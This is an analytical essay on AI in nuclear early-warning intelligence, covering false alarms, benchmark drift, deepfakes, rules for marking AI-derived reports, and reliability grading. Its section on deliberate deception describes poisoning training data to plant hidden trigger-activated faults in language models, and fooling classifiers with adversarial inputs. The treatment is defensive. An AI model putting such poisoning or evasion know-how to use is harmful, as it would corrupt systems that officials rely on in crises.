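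The opposite danger is a false attack that looks exactly like a real one. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and set off an alarm. The essay in the *Texas National Security Review* argues that an AI system combining data from all the warning sensors would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise reproduces the data that a real attack would generate. Only someone who looked beyond the sensor data could have told the difference.

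In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a handful of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more. Dumbacher uses the case to show how much can depend on one person's doubt. Petrov had never seen a nuclear attack, so people are also limited by scarce data, but he could reason about an unfamiliar situation from his idea of what an attack would be for. Current LLMs can write out the same argument, but it is unknown whether they would do so reliably in a real crisis, and there are very few real alarms to test them on.

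The text that LLMs are trained on is also biased, and is not a sound basis for estimating how the next nuclear crisis will go. It includes accounts of the Cuban missile crisis and other confrontations since 1945, in all of which leaders held back from using nuclear weapons, along with a great many novels and film plots in which leaders use them.

### Tests that go out of date

A model's track record is harder to rely on than an informant's because it covers only one version, and versions change quickly. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and found a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the newer model scored two or three points lower on several other tests, including one of reasoning over long documents. Anyone who had approved the old model for summarising long files would have had to test the new one from scratch.

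Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it, with a rate of 59%. This is worse than its predecessor's rate, but the two are not comparable because Artificial Analysis revised the test in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Benchmarks need such repairs, but because both the model and the test changed, the published figures cannot show whether the newer model guesses more.

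The same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it. Companies that host AI models often modify them to save money or time, such as by storing their internal numbers less precisely or capping the length of answers, and they sometimes introduce bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 hosted versions of six models whose internal numbers are public. Compared with copies the company ran itself, 24 of them scored measurably worse. These were commercial services, and nobody has published a similar comparison for classified networks. But a model on a classified network also runs on particular hardware with particular settings, so its score on the developer's machines is only a first estimate of how well it will perform there.

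A government can freeze one version of an AI model and keep using it. This keeps old tests useful and gives nuclear planners the predictable software they prefer. But a frozen model doesn't receive later corrections, and its information about the world becomes outdated. In a crisis, its analysis might not account for a rival's new defence minister or new type of launcher unless someone supplies that information.

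### Deliberate deception

The errors described so far can occur without a rival's involvement, but a rival can also try to mislead by tampering with a model's training data, its inputs, or the open sources that both people and models read.

An adversary can poison a model's training data by planting examples in it. The aim is usually to create a hidden fault, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen word or pattern appears. The fault is hard to find because a test exposes it only if the test happens to include that trigger. A large training set does not give much protection. In experiments that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, a few hundred planted documents were enough to give models of very different sizes such a fault, though a harmless one that made them produce gibberish.

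An adversary can also mislead a model without tampering with it. A classifier learns statistical regularities, which may differ from the features a person would use. An adversary can therefore sometimes alter an object or signal so that the classifier mislabels it while a human observer notices nothing odd. Armies have long used decoys to deceive human observers, such as the inflatable tanks of 1944, but the new risk is that a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy.

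Fabricated media are a problem for human-produced intelligence too, since an analyst who writes every word herself can still base a report on a fake video. Dumbacher gives two examples from the war in Ukraine, a 2022 deepfake (a convincingly altered or invented recording) in which President Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and one from 2023 in which President Putin appeared to announce full mobilisation. Her more troubling point is that American officials trying to verify a warning of attack may look at social media and foreign news for context, and can come across a fake just when they are looking for confirmation. A president with a phone can also see such clips before any analyst does.

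Two episodes suggest how fakes might affect a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes an article in which Polina Sinovets argues that Russia's disinformation campaign of October 2022, which falsely accused Ukraine of preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb", risked a war with NATO. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, AI-generated half-truths shaped how India and Pakistan saw each other during their conflict of May 2025. Neither account shows that a fake changed a nuclear decision.

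People are poor at spotting fakes. In 2024 Diel and colleagues pooled the results of 56 papers and found that overall human accuracy was about 56%, not reliably better than chance. Detection software works well in the laboratory but less well outside it. Chandra and colleagues tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated on the internet in 2024. The detectors scored between 45% and 50% lower on a standard performance measure than they had on older test sets, depending on whether the material was video, sound or still images. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of trained forensic analysts. Generators have since improved, so neither study is a safe guide to late 2026.

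In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) favors institutional remedies over digital tools. For intelligence services, that would mean asking who first released a picture and whether anyone can vouch for it, questions that do not depend on how convincing the picture looks. An even better test for a satellite photograph is to photograph the same place again with a satellite the government controls. A state without such satellites has to trust a commercial supplier or an ally.

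AI makes this problem worse because a model that summarises ten thousand posts about a border clash may draw on a fake video without any person having watched it. The analyst reads "multiple videos show explosions near the base" but doesn't see the footage, which might have looked wrong to her.

### Curveball and the case for testing machines

Human sources can also mislead intelligence agencies. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that he had helped to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Americans knew him by the codename Curveball. German officials kept American interviewers away from him, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of what he said. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell cited the laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case for war, but they did not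 exist. The CIA questioned Curveball in 2004, after the invasion, and then withdrew his reporting. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

The answers to all four standard questions gave reason to doubt him. He had a motive to lie, since he wanted to stay in Germany. His access was doubtful, because he had lost the relevant job years before some of the events he described. He had no track record, and the Americans could not arrange a proper second interview. A German official had warned a senior CIA officer in 2002 that he might be inventing things. The presidential commission that investigated the failure in 2005 also heard from analysts who had pressed their doubts and met hostility from their managers.

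A defender of AI can argue that almost all of these obstacles disappear with a machine. If the government owns the system, no foreign service can stop investigators from questioning it. A log can preserve the exact inputs and outputs. An investigator can remove one document and run the analysis again to see whether the conclusion depended on it, which nobody can do with a human memory. The model also isn't influenced by the hope of a visa or the fear of losing a promotion for contradicting a minister. Agahi thinks that AI could also improve how officials process and verify warning information.

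Testing at scale may be the greatest advantage AI systems have over human sources. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its true error rate on cases of that kind is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. (The bound is the error rate *p* at which the system would have a 5% chance of passing every test, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.) Three thousand tests without an error therefore put the rate below about one in a thousand. For an informant whose ten reports have all proved true, the same calculation rules out only error rates above 26%, and few informants ever produce enough reports to narrow that range.

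This argument is strong and holds for many tasks, but it has three weak points. The calculation is valid only if the tests resemble the case at hand, and they may not resemble a nuclear crisis. It also requires correct answers to score against. Finally, although a model has no career to protect, the officials who bought it and the company that sold it have their own interests, and they may be as reluctant to hear about its faults as Curveball's supporters were to hear about his.

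An LLM would probably not have judged Curveball's reports any better. They were detailed and numerous, and a model with only the text could not have learned that he wanted asylum. The traditional methods of checking a source worked when officers finally questioned him, but before the war officials had let his reports circulate without applying those methods properly.

AI-derived intelligence is easier to check than human-produced intelligence where many correct answers are known. Testers can measure a translation model on thousands of sentences that skilled linguists have translated, and a classifier that counts launchers on thousands of labelled photographs, provided they test the version in use and keep testing for deception. AI-derived intelligence is harder to check when it is a judgement about what a rival means to do. Human analysts' judgements about intent can't be compared with known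 answers either, but a questioner can ask a person how they know and why they are saying it, and then investigate the answers. In the case of the informant's brigade, a service could establish within an hour whether the translation had changed "might" to "will", but no amount of software testing could establish whether the brigade would move or what its commanders would mean by it.

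## Marking which intelligence came from AI

Checking human and AI-derived intelligence separately begins with record-keeping, because a linguist, for example, will recheck the translation of an informant's words only if she knows that a machine produced it. Whoever uses an AI system on a report notes what the system did, and the note stays with the report as other people shorten it, combine it with others and pass it on. The United States already requires some of this record-keeping, but its rules are weakest for the fast, secret reports that matter most in a nuclear crisis.

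### American rules

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the 18 agencies of the US intelligence community. Its Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgements and to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and conclusions. It does not mention AI, though a chatbot could reasonably count as a method. A 2024 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center called for updating the directive to clarify who owns AI-assisted analysis.

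ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), which governs citations, dates from 2015 and does not mention AI. Analysts must add an endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source, and describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as an informant's access or motives. They must keep a copy of short-lived sources, including chat transcripts, for at least a year. But the endnote should point to the most original usable source, so an analyst who has read only an AI summary of an intercept can cite the intercept without telling readers about the summary.

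Since December 2024, a supplement called ICS 206-01 has set out how to cite AI. According to Federal News Network, it covers classification models and generative AI, and replaces a 2017 standard that was not public. Ervin Zubic's checklist for practitioners, *ICS 206–01*, says analysts must document the tool's name, the model version and settings, the origin of the training data, and performance figures. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example for generative AI. The example names the platform and quotes the whole prompt, so a reader can at least see that the analyst asked for a report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. Pangea Research notes that the standard applies to publicly and commercially available information, so an LLM's summary of secret intercepts appears to fall outside it.

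The widest duty comes from ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Director Avril Haines signed three days before the change of administration. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies must also keep AI inputs and outputs traceable as far as feasible, audit their systems and list their models in a central registry. Staff remain responsible for any analysis that draws on AI.

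The duty to inform has large exceptions. An agency can withhold the notice to protect operations, sources or security, and nuclear intelligence often raises all three concerns. The duty also doesn't apply to free public AI tools that the agency has not modified, if staff use them lawfully and on the same terms as the public. It is unclear whether the directive binds the staff of military commands, because commands are not themselves among the 18 agencies. An analyst at one such command wrote the false report about the Chinese ship.

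All these rules appear in ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI has amended ICDs 203 and 505, but only on matters such as analyst training and references to repealed orders. The administration made a larger change when it revoked National Security Memorandum 25, from which ICD 505 takes its minimum risk practices. The duty to inform recipients is worded independently of the memorandum, so it should survive, but it is unclear how consistently agencies follow it.

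Congress's legislation has so far dealt more with managing AI than with marking the intelligence it produces. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards* summarises the Director's legal duty to maintain AI policies for the agencies. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in July that would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, a post that ICD 505 already requires. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October proposal to make the Pentagon's largest AI contractors report security incidents and worrying model behaviour. The proposal would not require analysts' reports to mark which intelligence came from AI.

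The 30 participants in a February 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance on where AI could be used in nuclear systems. The resulting report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), recommends that the United States distinguish human controls from machine-derived inputs as it modernises NC3.

### Britain and NATO

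Britain does not appear to have published an equivalent of ICD 505's duty to inform. Its assessment staff and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned a study of the problem from the Alan Turing Institute. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), by Megan Hughes and colleagues, recommends official guidance on explaining the uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, and a layered presentation that lets readers move from a short statement to the technical detail.

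NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to traceable AI in general terms. Two NATO technical standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778, are more practical. They specify how to write a machine-readable security label and bind it to a file. NATO designed them to carry secrecy classifications between countries' computer systems. A similar label could record AI use, if members agreed on what it should say.

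### Shanahan's proposal

Shanahan wants a stricter minimum for nuclear matters. He argues that officials should insist on "explicit disclosure of any use of GenAI" (generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound) whenever an assessment helps planners develop nuclear options. He warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the evidence.

Taken literally, the rule requires disclosure of a spelling correction by an LLM, because that falls under "any use". But it leaves out the classifier that labels a vehicle as a missile launcher and the ranking model that selects which fifty intercepts an analyst reads, because neither is "GenAI". A better rule would require disclosure whenever a careful reader would check the claim differently if she knew what the AI system had done. Translations, rankings and classifier labels would then need disclosure, but spelling corrections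 would not.

Timing is a harder problem because a naval report may reach a nuclear planner months later, when nobody remembers how the author wrote it. Authors therefore have to disclose their use of AI even in ordinary reports, which makes the rule much more burdensome than it first appears.

The person who signs the final assessment also can't reliably declare all AI use alone, because she may not know that another office used a translation model. Each office has to declare its own use, preferably through software that records it automatically. The signer then confirms that the declarations are complete, and the officer who releases the report checks that they are included.

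Some reports will still arrive with no declaration. It would be safer to circulate them marked "AI use unknown" than to block them all or assume that a person wrote them. Blocking them may delay a genuine warning, and assuming human authorship lets anyone avoid scrutiny by leaving the form blank. Officials should ask the originating office about AI use at once and, until it answers, not rely on the report as human-produced evidence. If they later discover undeclared AI use that affects the content, they should send a correction to everyone who received the report. Agencies already have procedures for revised and recalled intelligence products, and ODNI issued a memorandum on the subject in 2020.

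In a crisis, ICD 206 lets agencies issue a report without full sourcing and supply the rest within 30 days, by which time a nuclear crisis could be over. A similar exception for AI-derived intelligence could let officers postpone the detailed record, but they should always mark the intelligence before issuing the report, since a mark of one or two words takes seconds to add.

### What to record

A useful record lets someone who was not involved retrace the work. For an LLM it would contain:

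- the model's name and exact version, its settings, and the date
- the full prompt, including standing instructions and earlier messages in the conversation
- every document the model received, whether a person attached it or software retrieved it
- the model's original output
- the changes people made to that output
- the reviewer's name, and which original documents the reviewer opened

The prompt shows whether the analyst asked the AI a leading question. Comparing the AI's original output with the published text shows whether she reworked the argument or made only minor edits. The record should also list which sources the reviewer checked, because a signature is poor evidence of a review. If a reviewer opened only three of twelve source reports, later readers should know which three.

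Software can record most of this automatically. The full record may be long, and its list of inputs may expose secret sources, so it should stay in a restricted database. The report itself would carry a short mark and a reference number. An agency that has to remove sourcing details before sharing a report with an ally can usually keep the mark, because a word like "translated" rarely identifies an informant.

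To detect tampering, the system can compute a cryptographic hash of the report, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A digital signature on the hash and the record then shows which office issued them and whether either has changed since. The signature doesn't show that the record was accurate when it was signed, and it no longer helps once someone retypes a paragraph into a new document.

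The watermark that ICD 505 suggests has similar limits. If it is printed across the page, copying a paragraph into another document leaves it behind. Developers can also build a statistical watermark into text by making the model slightly more likely to choose certain words. This can survive copying, but translation and paraphrase weaken it, and it cannot show what material the model had processed.

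### A scale for mixed reports

"AI-derived" is too broad a label for reports that people and software produced together. Four marks would tell a reader much more:

| Mark | What the AI system did | What a reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Selected the document, which a person then read in full | What the search missed |
| Translated | Turned speech into text, or one language into another | The original wording of the important phrases |
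| Summarised | Shortened or merged documents | What the summary omits, and whether each sentence has a source |
| Concluded | Proposed the judgement, or labelled what a sensor recorded | Whether the evidence supports the judgement, ideally before seeing the model's answer |

The marks are ordered by how much of the judgement came from AI, not by how much damage an error is likely to do. One mistranslated verb can mislead a leader more than a poor conclusion that any reader would question. Each important claim in a report should therefore carry every mark that applies to it. American officials already do something similar when they mark each paragraph of a classified document with its own level of secrecy.

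Suppose the warning assessment based on the informant in the missile force makes three claims. The first is that sources expect missile units to deploy within days. A ranking model selected the twelve underlying reports, a translation model translated the informant's words into English, and an LLM summarised the reports in one paragraph, which the analyst quoted. This claim is marked "found, translated, summarised".

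The second claim is that eleven launchers have left their garrison. A classifier counted them in a satellite photograph, so the claim is marked "concluded". The third is that the rival is probably preparing for war. If the analyst reached this judgement herself, it needs no "concluded" mark of its own, but it carries the marks of the evidence it is based on. If she asked an LLM what the deployments meant and adopted its answer, the judgement is marked "concluded" even if she rewrote every word.

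A checker can now decide where to spend an hour. A linguist reads the informant's original words, finds that he said "might", and puts back the missing detail that a driver told him. The linguist corrects the sentence to say that one informant, citing a driver, thinks his brigade might be sent out at the weekend. A person has now translated the evidence and written the sentence, so the only AI mark left on it is "found". An imagery analyst counts the launchers by eye and gets nine, with two decoys. The claim about war may still be right, but it has lost much of its support, and the analyst who made it must reconsider.

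Removing an AI mark should require an analyst to return to the original material and write from it. Reading an AI summary and agreeing with it does not make the summary human-produced. Even when she works from the originals, the summary may have influenced what she looks for.

### How marking fails

Marks disappear most easily when someone summarises a marked report. If each person who rewrites a report keeps the mark nine times out of ten, it survives six rewrites in about 53% of cases (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Software can reduce the loss by copying the marks from quoted texts into each new text, but it cannot track a claim that an officer repeats aloud in a briefing. To measure the loss, an auditor would trace a sample of marked reports into later assessments and briefing notes and count how many marks remained. Working backwards from the briefings alone would miss claims whose sources nobody had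 recorded.

If nearly every report carries a mark, readers learn little from it. Vincent reports that the Pentagon has released its GenAI.mil service to millions of people and that eight companies have agreed to put their AI on its classified networks, so a plain "AI used" label might soon appear on almost every report. Suppose 2% of reports contain a serious error, and the label appears on 97% of those and 95% of the sound ones. Seeing the label should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance of error from 2% to only 2.04%. An auditor could detect overuse by counting marks. If one office marks everything "concluded" while a similar office uses the whole scale, staff in the first office may be marking defensively. The auditor could also check database logs to see whether readers open the originals more often when a claim carries a stronger mark.

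Some analysts will hide their use of AI because admitting it can make others trust them less. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reported 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use, but an analyst who expects no audit may still hide it. Auditors can compare declarations with the logs of official AI services. If an analyst declares no AI use in a report filed ten minutes after a long chatbot session on the same subject, the auditor should ask about it. Logs cannot show AI use on a private phone, so auditors might also ask analysts where particular sentences came from.

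Software that claims to detect AI-written text is a poor substitute for marking. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers and found that, on average, they wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Newer detectors may do better, but even a perfect one could not show whether a model drew the conclusion or only tidied an analyst's prose.

Staff may also leave out a mark because they don't know that a tool contains AI. A routine update might add a language model to a search box, or a contractor might deliver transcripts without explaining how it made them. Declarations and chatbot logs would not reveal these omissions, so the auditor has to start by comparing the agency's list of tools, including recent updates, with the model registry that ICD 505 requires. If an office uses an AI transcription tool every day and has never marked a report "translated",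 its staff probably don't know that the tool contains AI.

### How readers respond to labels

A mark is useful only if readers respond to it sensibly, and most experiments on this involve members of the public reading news or political messages. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in them, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written them. Labelling a headline "false" lowered belief about three times as much. Readers assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely by itself, which is a reason to state what the AI system did.

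*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels made almost no difference. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some participants that an AI system had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly all who saw a label believed it, yet the messages changed opinions by similar amounts in every group. The other study tested headlines, which assert facts that readers may doubt, while this one tested policy messages, which offer arguments that readers can judge for themselves. An intelligence assessment both asserts facts and offers arguments, so neither result applies to it directly.

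Professionals may react differently from the public. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. US national security professionals gave it less weight, which made their estimates less accurate. The study predates LLMs, and today's officers may be more trusting, but it shows that a label can lead experts to dismiss good evidence.

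Labels can also change how people read unlabelled material. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers were more likely to believe false headlines without them. They called this the implied truth effect. If it extends to intelligence, readers will take the absence of an AI label as assurance that the work is human, so "no AI used" and "AI use unknown" should be explicit marks.

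None of these experiments involved officers judging a nuclear warning. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop commonly agreed on the need for more psychological research into how people respond to information presented with or without AI analysis. An agency could run an inexpensive first test by planting one translation error in an assessment, marking the passage "AI used" for half the officers and "translated" for the rest, and counting how many in each group ask to see the original.

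## Grading the reliability of human sources and AI systems

A mark such as "translated" shows what an AI system did to a claim, but the reader also needs a grade showing how often the system gets such work wrong. Intelligence services have graded human sources for about eighty years, with mixed results, and their method doesn't suit AI systems.

### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed the usual scale during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. The Admiralty code, also called the NATO system, gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its information. The US Army's *FM 2-22.3* (2006), a manual on collecting intelligence from people, defines the grades roughly as follows:

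| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable: no doubts, and a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid reports | 2 | Probably true: logical, and consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, some valid reports | 3 | Possibly true: reasonably logical, and agrees with some other information |
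| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, some valid reports | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible but not logical, with nothing to compare it with |
| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid reports | 5 | Improbable: not logical, and contradicted by other information |
| F | Cannot be judged: no history | 6 | Cannot be judged: completely new |

The letter depends on what the source has reported before. A new source always gets an F, which means only that he has no record. Suppose the informant in the missile force is reporting for the first time. If his claim that the brigade might be sent out agrees with some other intelligence but is unconfirmed, the report is an F3. Curveball also had no track record, so he should have started as an F.

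NATO doctrine tells officers to judge the letter and the number independently, because an honest source can be mistaken and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. However, the definitions penalise surprising reports. A report that contradicts everything else gets a 5, which the Army manual treats as false. If a rival hid its preparations well, the one true report of a coming attack might initially get a 5.

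The code applies to single reports. Finished assessments, which combine many reports, use a different vocabulary. In American assessments, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, and a separate confidence level (low, moderate or high) describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can therefore call an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement, because one good report could change her mind. Britain uses two similar scales, the Probability Yardstick and the Analytical Confidence Rating.

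### How consistently officers use it

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace examined 695 grades that American officers had assigned in field exercises. Icard (2024) reports in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* that the letter and number matched in 87% of the grades (A1, B2, C3 and so on). About three-quarters were B2, and the officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. Some correlation between letter and number is natural, since reliable sources do report more truths, but a grade shared by three-quarters of reports does little to distinguish them.

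Officers also disagree about which grade is right. In a follow-up study, students on an intelligence course differed from the school's answer 15% of the time on the source and 49% of the time on the information. A flow chart of simple questions did not help. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes that result and a further experiment with 37 Army captains. Samet asked them how likely a report was to be true, knowing only that its source was "fairly reliable". Their answers ranged from 40% to 80%. Only about a quarter of the captains treated the two scales as independent. When they had both grades, the number for the information affected their estimates more than the letter for the source. Dropping two letters had about the same effect as dropping one number.

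Samet suggested replacing both grades with one probability that the report is true, based on all the evidence, including the source's measured record. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale.

The experiments are old and small, but the wording of the scale has hardly changed since. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* is more encouraging about finished assessments, arguing that evaluators apply the ICD 203 standards with at least fair consistency and that training can substantially improve their agreement. However, those evaluators were judging the quality of analysts' reasoning, not whether a source tells the truth.

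### Why the code does not fit AI

An officer who assigns a source a reliability letter considers whether it is authentic, trustworthy and competent. For a person, this involves looking at access and motives, which a model lacks in the ordinary sense. The officer is left with the model's record, but success at one task predicts success at another much less well for a model than for a person. A clerk in a missile brigade who has been right about fuel deliveries will probably be right about train timetables too, and his job gives a fair idea of what he doesn't know. A model may translate Russian superbly but miscount launchers in a photograph, and write with equal assurance about both. A single letter for the model would average its performance on unrelated tasks.

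To earn a credibility rating of 2, a claim must be logical and consistent with other information on the subject. An LLM draws on that information when it writes, so the claims it invents tend to be consistent with it. If a model has read ten reports about a rival's smuggling network and invents a shipment, the shipment will probably use a plausible port and a familiar company, and an officer who follows the definitions could give it a 2. Consistency is some evidence that a human source's claim is true, because the source usually hasn't read the other reports.

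### Error rates for sensor classifiers

A missile-warning classifier can miss a real missile or flag a harmless object, so its grade needs at least two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real missiles that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags. A detection rate means little on its own, since a system that flags every object detects 100% of missiles. The classifier gives each object a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more missiles but also produces more false alarms.

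Both rates depend on the test conditions. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that AI systems can fail in unfamiliar settings. Testers should therefore report separate rates for cloud, smoke, jamming and decoys, because an average over a thousand mostly clear nights could hide a complete failure in smoke.

Tests of a classifier should also include the people who read its alarms, because its detection rate is irrelevant if an operator dismisses every alarm after a night of false ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks to see how both the system and its operators behave.

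An AI system also needs a separate grade for each job it does. Agahi describes two possible uses of AI in warning besides flagging missiles: comparing a suspected launch's heat signature with those of earlier launches, and spotting odd readings that indicate a faulty sensor. A good record at comparing heat signatures would be almost no evidence that the system can spot faulty sensors.

Testers should publish the number of cases along with the rate. If a classifier detects 38 of 40 real launches, its measured detection rate is 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. When testers grade a system on detecting a massed attack, they should state that the test data were synthetic.

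### Tests for language models

An intelligence service should test an LLM on the task the model will do. For example, a service that wants a model to translate intercepted phone calls in a particular dialect should test it on such calls and count errors that change the meaning separately from clumsy phrasing.

When a model outputs probabilities, testers can also measure its calibration. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to each of 200 claims, and 150 turn out to be true. On that task, readers should treat its 90% as roughly 75%. A common summary measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the assigned probability and *o* is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. A claim at 90% adds 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false, so the 200 claims average 0.21. If the model had assigned 75% to each claim, the average would have been about 0.19,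 so overconfidence worsens the score.

Measuring calibration doesn't ensure that anyone uses the result well. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory note that it is still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information such models produce, or how it affects their trust in a system.

To grade a summary or assessment, a checker should trace each claim to its source document and count omissions. Suppose 97 of a summary's 100 claims have support, but it contains only 40 of the 50 facts an expert considers essential. Grading the claims alone would give the summary 97% and miss its main fault, the 10 omitted facts.

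None of these tests yields a grade for the statement that a rival is preparing for war. CSET notes that predictions about human interactions, unlike those based on physical laws, lack accurate models and directly observed data. Judgements about intentions should be graded "not tested", and an analyst who agrees with the model should have to justify that judgement from the evidence.

The British study by Hughes and colleagues proposes a simpler scheme. Analysts would combine only two technical measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, into one "statistical confidence" rating, which would inform the probability and confidence terms of the finished assessment. The study also recommends formal accreditation, in which each organisation tests its systems for particular problems and an outside programme approves its methods.

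Accreditation is a good idea because it makes someone other than the system's buyer responsible for checking the tests. The single rating is riskier because it could become another B2, a grade that most systems receive and few readers question. An analyst who uses it should at least list the task, the version and the two error rates with it.

### Two standards or one?

There are two reasonable positions on whether AI systems and people should have to meet the same standard.

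One argument for separate standards is that a shared grade would hide different dangers. An informant who lies corrupts his own reports, while a faulty translation model can put the same mistake into thousands of reports in one night. A grade of "A" also encourages readers to imagine a trustworthy person as the source. A new AI system has no operational record, so it seems fair to require more evidence before anyone relies on it.

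Senior British officials have behaved as if they agreed. Hughes and colleagues gave 16 of them a simulated crisis about election security, with invented output from a classifier. The officials examined it much more closely than they would normally examine other intelligence and wanted corroboration that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause, which matches the difference between what testers can and can't measure. (The exercise took place in January 2024, and attitudes may have changed.)

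The argument for one standard is that a leader should prefer a source that is right 95% of the time about a type of claim over one that is right 80% of the time, whether the source is human or AI. Demanding more from AI may lead leaders to act on worse evidence from people, and nobody has measured how often human reports graded B2 are correct. A state that discards its most accurate detector because it is AI will miss more attacks. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that refusing to use AI can breach the British requirement that assessments be comprehensive. There is also a precedent for a shared scale, since guidance from Britain's College of Policing lets officers grade a closed-circuit camera as "reliable" on the same scale as a human source.

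A camera only records an image, without concluding that the man in it is a burglar. A shared letter grade works for a device with few, familiar errors, but much less well for an AI system that writes conclusions.

Much of the disagreement disappears if services test informants and models differently but report the results on the same scale. They need different tests because asking about bribes is useless for assessing a model, and no informant can be run through 3,000 test cases. But services can express both results as the probability that a claim is true, as Samet proposed, and score both against what later proves true. A service could take its last 200 B2 reports with known outcomes and count how many were right. If the figure were 60%, officials who had been demanding 95% from a classifier on similar claims would have to justify the higher standard.

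A single accuracy figure is too crude for nuclear warning. Two sources can each be right 95% of the time even if one misses real attacks and the other reports attacks that aren't happening. A common standard for human sources and AI systems therefore has to measure false positives and false negatives separately. How strict it should be depends on the decision. For example, evidence good enough to justify photographing a ship again may be far too weak to justify boarding it.

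### A good system and a rare threat

Even a source with excellent error rates can raise mostly false alarms when what it reports is rare. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not describe any real system or the 2026 ship incident.

Suppose 10,000 ships are at sea and one carries parts for a nuclear weapon. An AI system flags 95% of ships that carry such parts and 1% of ships that don't. If it flags a ship, how likely is that ship to be carrying the parts?

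- The one guilty ship produces 0.95 flags on average (1 × 0.95).
- The 9,999 innocent ships produce about 100 flags (9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99).
- The total is 100.94 flags, of which 0.95 are correct.
- The flagged ship is therefore guilty with a probability of 0.95 ÷ 100.94, or about 0.9%.

Many people would guess 95%. But 95% is the chance that the system flags a guilty ship, whereas the commander needs the chance that a flagged ship is guilty. The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is

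P(guilty given a flag) = *db* ÷ [*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

where *b* is the base rate (the share of ships that are guilty), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. With the same system, the answer changes enormously with the base rate:

| Guilty ships | Chance that a flagged ship is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

Improving the detection rate would barely help here. Catching every guilty ship would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. For half of all flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the system could flag only about one innocent ship in 10,500.

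The system is still useful because it narrows 10,000 ships to about 100 that people can examine. A ship it doesn't flag has only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being guilty. A flag is a good reason to read a ship's cargo list, but sending armed men aboard calls for stronger evidence. Further evidence can quickly raise the probability that the ship is guilty, provided it is independent of the flag.

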